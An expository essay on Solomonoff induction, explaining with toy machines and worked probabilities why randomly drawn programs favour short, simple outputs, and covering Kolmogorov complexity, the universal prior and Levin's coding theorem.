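# Why randomly sampled programs favour short, simple models, and how far this explains learning

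## Hypotheses as programs, and learning by random draws

Inductive inference is reasoning from observations to predictions about things not yet observed. Suppose the observations so far are 0101. The rule "alternate, starting with 0" fits them and gives 0 as the next symbol. The rules "write 0101, then only 1s" and "write 01011 over and over" also fit, but they give 1. There are endlessly many other such rules, because any continuation can follow the first four symbols. All of these rules fit the data perfectly, so the data alone cannot settle which one to use for the fifth symbol.

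Philosophers have given conflicting advice about what to do when several theories fit the observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the advice to keep every theory that fits to Epicurus, and the advice to keep only the simplest to William of Ockham. Hume later asked what justifies drawing any conclusions from experience.

A more recent proposal, which goes back to the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, represents the competing rules as computer programs and bases their probabilities on how likely each program is to be written at random. Suppose a learner writes programs at random, discards those that contradict the data and predicts with one that is left. A program that needs few instructions turns up far more often than one that needs many, so the program the learner uses tends to be simple. Stating this idea exactly requires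 some formal definitions.

Many learning problems can be written as predicting how a string of symbols continues. Rathmanner and Hutter treat classification this way by writing down each known object followed by its class, then the new object, and asking what comes next. Curve fitting works the same way, with points and values in place of objects and classes. Solomonoff (2013), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, which goes back to a 1984 workshop talk, claimed that every induction problem is equivalent to extrapolating a long sequence. Somebody still has to decide how to encode ravens or share prices as symbols.

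### A rule is a program that keeps going

At the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference on artificial intelligence, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that all mathematical problems could be put in one form, that of finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff objected that continuing a sequence did not have this form. McCarthy asked whether, if a machine produced the beginning of the sequence and then continued, one would not accept the rest as a reasonable extrapolation. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, the participants took the idea no further.

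The later theory uses the same notion of a hypothesis as McCarthy's question. A hypothesis about a sequence is a program that prints the sequence and keeps going, and its prediction is whatever it prints next. More generally, a program is a finite string of bits that a fixed machine turns into an output or a prediction rule, such as one that takes a picture and returns a label. The rule "alternate, starting with 0" becomes a few instructions in a loop, while a rule with no pattern becomes a program that stores its output symbol by symbol.

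The fixed machine is usually a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states and unlimited tape to read from and write on. There are infinitely many Turing machines, each built for its own task, but a universal machine can imitate any of them when given a suitable opening string, so the learner has to guess only the program and not the machine as well. For each machine T there is a finite string r such that, for any program p, the universal machine does with r followed by p whatever T does with p. Programmers call such an opening string an interpreter. Someone whose computer runs only one language can use it to write an interpreter for a second language, load the interpreter, and then type programs in the second language.

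So a learner who fixes one universal machine excludes only the rules that no machine can compute. This is an assumption about the world, but a mild one compared with those that most statistical models make. The choice of machine also affects how many bits each rule takes, because a rule that is short on one machine may need a long interpreter in front of it on another.

### Why a program has to mark its own end

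The natural way to write a program at random is to flip a fair coin for each bit. Any particular string of n bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. These values don't form a probability distribution over programs of all lengths, because the 2ⁿ strings of each length n have a total weight of 1, so the sum over all lengths is infinite. Gács and Vitányi list this among the technical problems of Solomonoff's first report on the subject, which dealt with it by using an ad hoc extra factor that shrinks as strings get longer.

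The sum goes wrong because it counts some runs of coin flips more than once. Suppose that 10 and 101 are both programs. A run that starts 1, 0, 1 starts with both, so adding their probabilities, 1/4 and 1/8, counts that run twice. It is also unclear which program the learner has drawn. Both problems disappear if no program is the beginning of another. Any run of flips then starts with at most one program, and the probabilities of different programs add up to 1 or less. Such programs are called self-delimiting, or prefix-free. The machine can recognise where each one ends from the bits alone, without a blank space or third symbol.

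One simple way to arrange this is to close each description with an end marker. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) describes a language in which this marker is the string "END", encoded in bits, which appears nowhere else in the description. The learner draws a string of a fixed length and reads only up to the first "END". If the string has no marker, or the part before it is not a valid description, the learner uses a rule that always outputs 0.

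Solomonoff gets a similar effect from tapes that move in only one direction. His machine reads coin flips one at a time and cannot erase a symbol it has written. To find the probability that random flips produce output beginning with a string x, one lists every input that does so, then removes any input that extends another on the list. No two of the remaining inputs can occur together, so their probabilities add. This suits prediction well, because a rule for continuing a sequence has no natural last symbol and its program may print indefinitely.

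### Guess and check

With a machine and a coin in place, the learning procedure takes four steps.

1. Fix a universal machine, without looking at the data.
2. Flip a fair coin until the machine has a complete program.
3. Run the program.
4. If the output begins with the data, keep the program and stop. Otherwise throw it away and go back to step 2.

Buzaglo and colleagues call this guess and check, and credit the procedure to Chiang and colleagues (2023). Both groups use it on neural networks, drawing random weights instead of a random program. The procedure is still used in research. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) lays it out in four steps and relaxes the check to suit numerical data. The learner accepts a draw when its error on the training data is at most a small threshold, 0.01 in one set of experiments, whereas a program for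 bits has to match exactly. The paper also specifies that the draw does not depend on the training set, so the data enter the procedure only at the check. If the data influenced the guess, the learner would no longer be drawing from a fixed distribution, and the reasoning below would fail.

The probabilities are easy to track in a toy machine with only four programs. The machine is far from universal, but its programs are self-delimiting and their probabilities add up to exactly 1.

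| Program | Output | Chance of drawing it | Fits 0101? | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000… | 1/2 | no | |
| 10 | 010101… | 1/4 | yes | 0 |
| 110 | 010111… | 1/8 | yes | 1 |
| 111 | 011001… | 1/8 | no | |

Two of the four programs fit the data, so the chance that a single random draw fits, called the acceptance probability, is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The average number of draws the learner needs is the inverse of this probability, here 8/3. The table doesn't explain why simple rules should come up more often, because giving the alternating rule a shorter program than its rival was an arbitrary choice.

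On a real universal machine, unlike in the toy, step 3 may never finish. Some programs run for ever without printing anything, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so a learner who followed the steps exactly could wait for ever on one draw. Partly for this reason, the literature mostly treats the procedure as a definition. Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation*, base their account of everyday reasoning on QUERY, a universal machine that does essentially what the four steps do, for any prior program and any condition. They say they do not intend anyone to execute it that way. QUERY specifies the distribution an answer should come from, and quite different algorithms can then try to reach that distribution faster.

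### The first accepted draw is a sample from the posterior

Two terms from Bayesian statistics describe what guess and check does. The prior is the set of probabilities that hypotheses have before the data come in. Here the coin and the machine fix it between them: the prior probability P(h) of a hypothesis h is the chance that a random draw yields a program for h, and if several programs compute the same rule, their chances add. The posterior is the set of probabilities after conditioning on the data. When each hypothesis either fits the data or contradicts them, conditioning is a simple operation. Hypotheses that contradict the data drop to zero. The others keep their prior probabilities, divided by the acceptance probability A so that the total comes to 1 again:

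P(h | data) = P(h) / A if h fits the data, and 0 if it does not.

On each draw, the learner draws and accepts a hypothesis h with probability P(h) if h fits the data, and with probability 0 if it does not. It accepts some hypothesis with probability A. Because the draws are independent, the first accepted draw is h with probability P(h)/A if h fits the data, and 0 otherwise. This is the posterior probability of h, so the first accepted draw is an exact sample from the posterior.

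The learner accepts a fitting h in round one with probability P(h), in round two with probability (1 − A)P(h), in round three with probability (1 − A)²P(h), and so on. Adding these gives a total probability of P(h)/A that the learner accepts h. Statisticians call this method rejection sampling.

In an example from Freer and colleagues, a learner draws whole numbers from 1 to 180, all equally likely, until it gets one divisible by 2, 3 and 5. This takes thirty draws on average. The numbers that pass are 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180, and they are still equally likely after the check, at 1/6 each. In the toy machine, the alternating rule starts out twice as probable as the other rule that fits the data, and it ends up twice as probable, at 2/3 against 1/3. Checking against the data removes hypotheses but doesn't change the relative odds of those that remain, so if the simple ones among them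 are more probable than the complicated ones, they already were in the prior.

Sampling differs from two related methods that use the same posterior. A learner who guesses and checks on the toy machine ends up with one program and predicts from it, so about two-thirds of such learners predict 0 and the rest predict 1. Solomonoff's own method, which is close in spirit to Epicurus, keeps every surviving program, weights each by its probability and gives 0 a 2/3 chance. A strict follower of Ockham would take the most probable surviving program and predict 0 every time. The three methods often agree when one hypothesis has nearly all of the posterior probability. When many hypotheses share it, a single draw can easily land on one that is neither the shortest nor the most probable.

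### Solomonoff's part, and three questions to keep apart

Solomonoff contributed the distribution to draw from, not the loop of drawing and rejecting. Gács and Vitányi recount that in a 1960 report he proposed giving a sequence of symbols the probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces it on a general-purpose computer. He wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that would improve on the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose probability course he knew from his student days in Chicago. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, developed several versions, including one that sets prior probabilities by the lengths of the inputs a universal Turing machine needs to produce the sequence. He acknowledges in the abstract that the paper presents few rigorous results. The length of the shortest program,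 now usually called Kolmogorov complexity after the Russian mathematician who arrived at it independently, was a by-product of this work.

The claim that random programs lead to simple and reliable models combines claims that need separate arguments. Once the machine is fixed, one can prove that the draws favour simplicity by counting strings. Whether a simple survivor deserves more trust than a complicated one is much less clear. The bias comes from the coin and the machine, which had no part in producing the data, so it takes a further argument to get from "this program was likely to turn up" to "this program is likely to be right about the fifth symbol". Neither people nor neural networks in ordinary training learn by feeding coin flips to a Turing machine, so anyone who uses guess and check to explain how these learners work has to show that what the learners do instead favours much the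 same hypotheses.

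## Why short programs take the largest share of random draws

A learner who chooses each bit by flipping a fair coin gets any particular three-bit program one time in eight, and any particular ten-bit program one time in 1,024. Every extra bit halves the chance, because the coin has to land the right way once more. So a self-delimiting program of length l bits has probability 2⁻ˡ.

That completes the argument that short programs are likely. But a learner compares a program's output with the data, and many programs, some short and some long, can produce the same output. Showing that simple outputs are also likely takes more care.

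### The same count with strings of fixed length

The argument also works when every draw has the same length. Suppose the learner draws a string of L bits, with all 2ᴸ strings equally likely, and the machine uses only the first l bits. The other L − l bits can take any values without changing what the machine does, so 2ᴸ⁻ˡ of the strings make it run the same program. That program's share of the draws is 2ᴸ⁻ˡ/2ᴸ = 2⁻ˡ.

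The result no longer depends on L and is the same as with coin flips. The two procedures differ only in whether the learner stops flipping once the machine has a complete program or continues to L flips, with the machine ignoring the extra ones. If L is 10, a three-bit program accounts for 128 of the 1,024 strings and a ten-bit program for just one. The procedures give different results for programs longer than L, which cannot turn up in a draw of L bits. Some strings then end before the machine has found a complete program, and the machine's designer has to decide what happens to them. The language with the "END" marker assigns them the rule that always outputs 0.

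A drawn string's effective length is the number of its bits that affect what it does. All the strings here have the same actual length, so how often a program comes up depends on its effective length.

Biologists have worked out a case of this in detail. In many models of how a genetic sequence determines a molecule's shape or some other trait, a few outcomes account for most of the sequences. Greenbury and Ahnert (2015), in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, suggested that this happens because only some parts of a sequence affect the outcome. Their model takes strings of 16 bits and reads each from the left up to the first "11", which acts as a stop signal. Each opening gives a different outcome, and the bits after the stop don't affect it. An outcome whose opening has l bits, including the stop, therefore accounts for 2¹⁶⁻ˡ strings and has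 frequency 2⁻ˡ. The shortest opening, "11", accounts for a quarter of all the strings, while an opening that needs all 16 bits accounts for only one string. The remaining 2,584 strings, about 4% of the total, contain no "11", and the model assigns them to an "undefined" outcome.

The model is still in use. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* describes a version with strings of twelve letters, each 0, 1 or 2. The outcome is the part of the string before the first 2, which acts as the stop. The counting is the same as before, except that each extra letter divides an outcome's share by three.

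The free positions can also come before the end. Richard Dawkins's biomorphs are branching figures that a computer draws from a short list of numbers, which he called genes. Eight positions in the list encode the lines available for the drawing, and a ninth sets the number of growth stages. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* points out that a figure that stops growing early never uses some of those lines, so the positions that encode them can hold anything. A figure with few stages therefore has a short effective length, even though its list of genes is as long as any other.

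*From genotypes to organisms* (2020) notes that most positions in real sequences are somewhere between fixed (only one letter works) and free (any letter works). It estimates the number of sequences that produce an outcome by multiplying together the number of letters each position can hold. This gives an effective length even when nothing marks where the useful part of a sequence ends. With RNA's four letters, a position that must hold one particular letter uses two bits, one that can hold either of two letters uses one bit, and one that can hold any letter uses none. Adding these up over the whole sequence gives the effective length l, and the outcome's share of random draws is 2⁻ˡ.

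### A machine with eight-bit outputs

In the four-program machine, the alternating rule had a short program only because someone gave it one. A slightly larger machine can get short programs by repeating patterns. All its outputs are eight bits long, and it accepts three kinds of program:

- "0" followed by two bits prints those two bits four times.
- "10" followed by four bits prints those four bits twice.
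- "11" followed by eight bits prints those eight bits.

There are 4 programs of three bits, 16 of six bits and 256 of ten bits. The opening bits specify how many more the machine should read, so the programs are self-delimiting. Their probabilities add up to 4/8 + 16/64 + 256/1024 = 1.

The string 01010101 has a program of each kind. The machine prints it after reading 001, 100101 or 1101010101, so its probability is 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/1024 = 145/1024. The string 01100110 repeats after four bits but not after two, so it has only the two longer kinds of program, and its probability is 17/1024. A string such as 01101000, which has neither kind of repetition, has only the longest kind of program, which writes it out in full.

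| Kind of output | Example | Probability of each | How many there are | Share of all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats after two bits | 01010101 | 145/1024 | 4 | 580/1024 |
| Repeats after four bits but not two | 01100110 | 17/1024 | 12 | 204/1024 |
| No such repetition | 01101000 | 1/1024 | 240 | 240/1024 |

Counting strings of fixed length gives the same figures. Of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, 145 make the machine print 01010101. Of these, 128 begin with 001, 16 begin with 100101, and one is 1101010101.

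If the learner drew eight-bit outputs directly, each would have probability 1/256, or 4/1024. Drawing programs and running them on the machine instead makes 01010101 about 36 times as likely and 01101000 a quarter as likely. The shortest program for 01010101 supplies 128/1024 of its total probability of 145/1024, and the two longer programs add about 13% to that 128/1024.

### What the count depends on

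The bias appears because the learner draws descriptions of outputs rather than the outputs themselves. If every string of n bits were equally likely, each would have probability 2⁻ⁿ, and a regular string would have no advantage over an irregular one. Banerjee (2026) draws this contrast in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* applies it to the world as a whole, assuming that the program that generates the world's history is uniformly random but the history itself is not.

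A learner who draws outputs directly can't learn anything from data. After seeing 0101010, it has two possible strings left, 01010100 and 01010101, and they are equally likely. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) compared a learner like this with neural networks. The task was to learn a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs, given the correct answers for 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit the 64 known answers, one for each way of filling in the rest. The learner picked one of these rules at random, all equally likely, and did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

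Drawing descriptions at random favours some outputs only if those outputs come from more descriptions than others do. Suppose the machine prints the eight bits it reads. No string has any free bits, so each output comes from exactly one string and again has probability 1/256. The same is true if the machine scrambles the strings first, provided that two different strings never give the same output. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) expect simple outputs to be favoured under several conditions, one of which is that the inputs far outnumber the outputs. They note that the probabilities otherwise have little room to vary.

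Free bits create a bias only if some outputs leave more of them than others. A machine that reads ten bits, ignores the last two and prints the other eight has no bias, because exactly four input strings produce each output. In the pattern-repeating machine, by contrast, a two-bit pattern leaves seven of the ten bits free, a four-bit pattern leaves four, and a string written out in full leaves none.

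Finally, the learner must fix the language before seeing the data. Someone who has already seen 01101000 could build a machine that swaps it with 01010101, printing one wherever the old machine printed the other. The same arithmetic would then give 01101000 a probability of 145/1024. So "simple" in this argument means "has a short program on the machine in use", and showing that this matches what people ordinarily call simple takes a separate argument.

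### Short programs, simple outputs and typical draws

People often use the counting argument to support three claims:

1. A given short program is likelier than a given long one.
2. A simple output is likelier than a complex one.
3. Most draws give simple outputs.

A program that is d bits shorter than another is exactly 2ᵈ times as likely to be drawn, on any machine that uses self-delimiting programs and reads bits chosen by fair coin flips.

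An output with a short program can't be rare, because that program alone guarantees it a certain minimum probability. But on an arbitrary machine, an output with no short program can still be common if it has enough long ones. Suppose the designer changes the pattern-repeating machine so that all 256 programs beginning with "11" print 01101000. That string now has probability 256/1024, while 01010101 loses its longest program and drops to 144/1024. This makes 01101000 more likely than 01010101, even though its shortest program is ten bits long and 01010101 has a three-bit program.

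A universal machine rules this out, up to a constant. The key step, given by Banerjee, is that if k programs of length n all print x, then some program of about n − log₂ k bits, plus a constant that doesn't depend on x, prints it too. In the altered machine, k is 256 and n is 10, so a universal machine would have a program for 01101000 of about two bits plus that constant. Roughly, if many long programs give the same output, one can describe that output briefly by describing what the programs have in common. The altered machine has no such short program because it can only repeat patterns and print one fixed string. Levin's coding theorem turns this step into a general result about universal machines.

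Something can be likely under random draws because it has a short description, or because it has many descriptions whose differences don't matter. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests the choice of a coordinate system for the universe as an example of the second case, since a description has to pick one but any of them would do. For outputs of a universal machine, the probability contributed by the shortest description matches the total from all descriptions up to a constant factor. The article argues that the two can differ by more than that when one ranks hypotheses that assign probabilities, though the overall predictions still agree up to a constant factor.

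The claim that most draws are simple doesn't follow from either of the others. Dingle and colleagues point out that each simple output may be far more likely than each complex one, but there may be so many more complex outputs that together they still come up more often. In a lottery, someone with a hundred tickets is much more likely to win than anyone with one ticket, but if a million people have one ticket each, the winner is probably one of them.

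*Distribution of genotype network sizes in sequence-to-structure genotype-phenotype maps* (Manrubia and Cuesta, 2017) describes a model in which the two effects cancel exactly. In its simplest case, an outcome depends only on the first l positions of a sequence of length L. With two letters, there are 2ˡ such outcomes for each l, and each is compatible with 2ᴸ⁻ˡ sequences, so the product is 2ᴸ for every l. A sequence is compatible with one outcome for each l from 0 to L, and the model assigns it to one of them at random, each with probability 1/(L + 1). Every value of l therefore gets the same share of the draws.

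If L is 100, an outcome that depends on ten positions is 2⁸⁰ times as likely as one that depends on ninety. Despite this strong preference for short descriptions, outcomes that depend on ten positions or fewer take only 11 of the 101 equal shares, or about 11% of the draws.

In the pattern-repeating machine, by contrast, most draws (784 out of 1,024) give a patterned output. This is because its designer used "0", which begins half of all runs of coin flips, to introduce the shortest patterns. If "0" instead introduced an eight-bit string to print in full, and "11" introduced a two-bit pattern, the probability of 01010101 would be 41/512 and that of 01101000 would be 1/512. The alternating string would still be 41 times as likely, but the four simplest outputs would together get only 32% of the draws, and the 240 outputs without a pattern would get 47%.

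The share of random draws that short programs take depends on how fast the number of programs grows with length. In Greenbury and Ahnert's stop-signal model, an opening ends at its first "11", so the number of possible openings grows by a factor of only about 1.62 with each extra bit, while the probability of each one halves. The total share of each length therefore shrinks by about a fifth per bit, and half of all strings reach their stop within the first four bits.

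Mingard and colleagues used a method based on data compression to measure the complexity K of the rules computed by neural networks with random weights. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. When the weights were drawn from a narrow range, the probability of each rule fell with K at about the rate needed to cancel this growth, so random draws were spread almost evenly across levels of complexity. When the weights were drawn from a much wider range, nearly all draws produced complex rules, even though they estimated that the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule.

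A weak version of the claim holds. If programs can be of any length, the shares of the different lengths add up to at most 1, so they must eventually become negligible as length increases. For any percentage below 100, at least that percentage of completed draws therefore fall within some finite length. But that length could be arbitrarily large, even a billion bits, and a typical billion-bit program isn't simple.

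### Does the universal prior count simplicity twice?

The universal prior is the probability that a universal machine fed fair coin flips produces a given output. It equals the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all programs that print the output, where l is each program's length. In *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, Lucius Bushnaq (2025) asked whether this formula rewards simplicity twice, through the weight 2⁻ˡ and through the number of programs.

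His example uses dead code, instructions that a program contains but never executes. Take a 1,000-bit program that makes a prediction x₁, and add a line that stores an arbitrary 1,000-bit string and does nothing with it. The result is a program of a little over 2,000 bits that still predicts x₁. There are nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such programs, one for each string. Suppose that a rival prediction, x₂, needs a 2,000-bit program. Among programs of roughly that length, those predicting x₁ already vastly outnumber those predicting x₂, even before weighting. If the weights then favour x₁ by another factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the formula seems to count the same advantage twice.

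One reply was that any useless block that fits in front of the shorter program also fits in front of the longer one, so the ratio between their weights stays at 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Another was that dead code adds little to the total. If it takes g bits to mark where the useless string begins and ends, each padded program has 2,000 + g bits and a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵍ. The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ padded programs together have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵍ, which raises the total for x₁ from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰(1 + 2⁻ᵍ). If g is 10, that is an increase of about 0.1%.

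The same calculation applies to useless strings of any other length. Adding a bit doubles the number of possible strings and halves the weight of each, so if g were fixed, every length would contribute the same amount and the total over all lengths would be infinite. But the machine needs more bits to recognise the end of a longer block, so g increases with length, and it has to increase fast enough to keep the total finite. Whatever this total is, padding multiplies the weights of both programs by the same factor.

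So the universal prior counts simplicity only once. Giving each of the 2ᴸ⁻ˡ strings that begin with a program the program's full weight of 2⁻ˡ would count it twice, because counting the strings and using the weight are two ways to calculate the same probability. Subwiki's *Equivalence of random coinflips view and minimal programs view* illustrates this with very small machines. One of them prints x as soon as it reads a 0, then stops if the next bit is 0 or adds a y if it is 1. To find the chance that its output begins with x, one can add the probabilities of the complete inputs 00 and 01, which gives 1/4 + 1/4, or take the probability of the shortest sufficient input, 0, which is 1/2. Adding all three probabilities gives 1, which is wrong because half the time the first bit is a 1 and the machine prints nothing.

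Bushnaq also proposed a prior that gives equal weight to every program below some huge length, 10⁹⁰ bytes in his example, and decays exponentially as usual only beyond that length. If one program is 1,000 bits shorter than another, it has room for 1,000 more bits of dead code below the limit, and so has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many padded versions. All the versions have equal weight, so the shorter program's prediction is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable. Bushnaq concluded that this prior would behave almost exactly like the universal one, and the respondent who had calculated the effect of dead code agreed with him about the exponential decay.

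Some of the disagreement in the discussion came from confusing these two priors. Dead code produces all of the bias when program length is capped and every program has equal weight, but it makes almost no difference when there is no cap and the weights are 2⁻ˡ. The capped case is the fixed-length counting argument again, with dead code in place of the bits that the machine never reads.

Giving every program equal weight produces the full bias toward simple strings only if programs can contain unused bits. The pattern-repeating machine's 276 programs contain none. If a learner picked one of them uniformly at random, 01010101 would come up with probability 3/276, because three programs produce it, and 01101000 with probability 1/276. The alternating string would be three times as likely as the irregular one, compared with 145 times under coin flips. To recover the full bias, the learner has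 to give equal weight to all 1,024 ten-bit strings, and the machine has to ignore the bits it doesn't need.

Bushnaq became interested in this through singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks. In that theory, the prior over a network's weights is usually uniform, and simpler hypotheses get more probability because more settings of the weights produce them. He took the capped prior to show that this is compatible with what is recommended for programs in algorithmic information theory. The capped prior does show that a uniform prior over a fixed number of bits can favour short descriptions. One would still have to check whether a particular network's weights have free bits the way padded programs do.

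Another reply went further and argued that exponential decay is the smallest penalty on length that any prior over programs can have. The number of programs up to a given length grows exponentially, so their probabilities must shrink at least as fast to add up to 1. If the language has exponentially many programs, this is true of the average program of each length, but not of every program, since a prior can give half its probability to one program a million bits long and divide the rest among the others. If a prior gives programs of the same length equal probability, however, the claim holds for all of them.

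Bushnaq thought this was important because people have long argued about whether building a length penalty into the prior is justified. If the learner draws uniformly from strings with free bits, the penalty needs no further assumption. But someone who doubts that short programs deserve more trust can ask why the learner should draw programs uniformly, when drawing outputs uniformly is just as even-handed and gives no preference for simplicity.

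## From random programs to Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

On the pattern-repeating machine, the shortest program for a string can be found by listing every program that prints it. On a universal machine, infinitely many programs print each string, but the shortest still has a definite length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and stop.

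### Strings with and without a short program

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives 01 repeated a million times as an example of a string with a short description. The string is two million bits long, but a program to print it needs only an instruction to print 01 and the number of repetitions. The number one million takes 20 bits, so with the instruction and a marker for the end of the number, the whole program might take a few hundred bits.

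The other string records two million flips of a fair coin. It almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so its program has to store every bit. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, gives the bound K(x) ≤ n + 2 log₂ n + c for any string of n bits. The 2 log₂ n bits, about 42 here, mark where the stored string ends, and c is the length of the instruction to copy it out.

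Almost all strings, like the coin flips, can barely be compressed. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ programs shorter than n − d bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one n-bit string in 2ᵈ has a complexity below n − d. For example, fewer than one in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

Two million coin flips are equally likely to produce either string. Kolmogorov complexity distinguishes them because it is a property of the string itself rather than of the process that produced it.

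A string can also be simple without looking regular. The digits of π appear evenly distributed, so a code based on how often each digit occurs needs about 3.3 bits per digit, or 33 billion bits for the first ten billion digits. Bédard points out that one could instead send the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) and the number of digits wanted.

Gács describes a case in between, which he credits to the mathematician Leonid Levin. A ruling party wins just over 99% of the vote in thirty consecutive elections, and in every second result the digit after 99 is the next digit of π. A program that computes π has to store only half of these thirty digits. This saves about 50 bits, but the code for computing π could easily be longer than that. With thousands of elections, the saving would be much larger and the code for π would stay the same length.

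### Changing the machine

The length of the shortest program for π, like every other value of K, depends on the machine. The invariance theorem limits how much K can differ between universal machines.

Let U and V be two universal machines, and let r be the interpreter that makes U imitate V. Suppose that q is the shortest program for x on V. Then U prints x when it reads r followed by q. This program has |r| + K_V(x) bits, where |r| is the length of r, and U's shortest program for x can't be longer than that:

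K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |r|.

An interpreter s for the opposite direction gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |s|. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. This bound is the same for every string x because neither interpreter depends on x.

The proof assumes that U reads q exactly as V would. Bédard mentions a universal machine that instead reads a row of 1s and decodes q from the number of 1s. Its programs are exponentially longer, and the theorem fails for it.

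Suppose a Lisp interpreter written in Python takes 100,000 bits, and a Python interpreter written in Lisp takes the same. If one string's complexity in Lisp exceeds another's by more than 200,000 bits, it is also more complex in Python. For smaller differences, the order can reverse. We therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether 0101 is simpler than 0110.

### Adding up all the programs

The universal prior counts every program for x, not just the shortest. Its discrete version, for programs that stop after printing x, is

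m(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that make the machine print x and stop.

Solomonoff had this sum in mind in the 1960s, but it is infinite even for a single string unless programs are self-delimiting. Bédard shows this with a machine that ignores its input and always prints x. On the universal machine, an interpreter for this machine followed by any string is a program for x.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin arrived at the shortest-program measure in 1966, independently of Solomonoff and Kolmogorov. According to Bédard, Kolmogorov was interested in information and Chaitin in randomness, rather than in induction. In the mid-1970s, Chaitin and Kolmogorov's former student Levin introduced the version with self-delimiting programs, which makes the sum finite.

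On the pattern-repeating machine, the shortest program for 01010101 supplies most of its probability. It is less obvious that this holds on a universal machine. Bédard imagines a string with three programs of the minimum length and four that are one bit longer. All seven together have five times the probability of a single shortest program. The number of such programs might grow with the length of the string, and then K(x) would be a poor guide to m(x).

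### The coding theorem

Levin's coding theorem rules this out. There is a constant c such that, for every string x,

2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x)).

K(x) equals −log₂ m(x) up to an additive constant. The sum m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest program alone contributes that much.

To prove the upper bound, we must show that a string x with a high total probability m(x) also has a short program. The proof constructs that program by giving each string a codeword whose length depends on m(x).

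1. Run all programs at once, by taking turns. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) sets out a schedule: first one step of program 1, then step 2 of program 1 and step 1 of program 2, and so on. Every program that ever stops will stop at some point in this schedule.
2. Keep a running total for each string x. Whenever a program p prints x and stops, add 2^(−|p|). The total for x rises towards m(x).
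3. Whenever the total for x reaches a higher power of two than before, say 2⁻ᵏ, give x a new codeword of k + 1 bits. Choose it so that no codeword is the beginning of another.

Bédard works through the start of such a run:

| Program that stops | Output | New total for that output | New codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 01 | 1/16 | 00000 |
| 00110 | 11011 | 1/32 | 000010 |
| 000 | 1 | 1/8 | 0001 |
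| 011101 | 11011 | 3/64 | none |
| 111 | 11011 | 11/64 | 0010 |

The string 11011 gets a six-bit codeword when its total reaches 1/32. The next program for it brings the total to 3/64, which is still below 1/16, so the string gets no new codeword. A three-bit program then takes the total past 1/8, and the string gets a four-bit codeword.

The construction works only if it never runs out of codewords. Each codeword corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with it. A codeword of l bits has an interval of length 2⁻ˡ, and two codewords have non-overlapping intervals if neither is a prefix of the other. The shortest codeword for x takes up a length of at most m(x)/2, the next shortest at most m(x)/4, and so on, so all of x's codewords fit within a length of m(x). The values of m(x) for all strings add up to at most 1, so there is room for every codeword.

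The free space must also not end up in pieces too small to use. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) treats this as a computer memory allocation problem. Always using the leftmost free piece that is large enough solves it. The free pieces then all have different sizes, each a power of two, so those smaller than a request can't add up to its size. If enough space is free in total, one piece is therefore large enough. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) credits Levin, Claus-Peter Schnorr and Chaitin with independently discovering that one can assign codewords this way, in whatever order the requests arrive.

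Now build a machine T that takes a codeword as its program. T carries out the whole procedure from the beginning until it assigns that codeword, and then prints the string that received it. T can find the end of its program by reading another bit only when the bits so far are the beginning of some longer codeword already on its list. The shortest codeword for x has at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 bits. The universal machine can imitate T after reading an interpreter of some fixed length t, so

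K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + 2 + t,

which is the upper bound with c = 2^(t+2).

In the table, this gives no shorter program for 11011, whose codeword is longer than the program 111. It helps when a string has many long programs and apparently no short one. If 2²⁰ different 50-bit programs print x, their total probability is 2⁻³⁰. T then has a program for x of at most 31 bits, and the universal machine has one of at most 31 + t bits.

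So all the longer programs together can raise the probability of x above that of its shortest program by at most a constant factor c. No string can therefore have more than c shortest programs, because each contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the string's probability. *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (Day, 2009) reports a suggestion that the theorem connects Bayes' theorem to Occam's razor. A Bayesian adds up the probabilities of every way to produce the data, while someone applying Occam's razor picks the shortest, and for outputs of a universal machine the two methods give nearly the same ranking.

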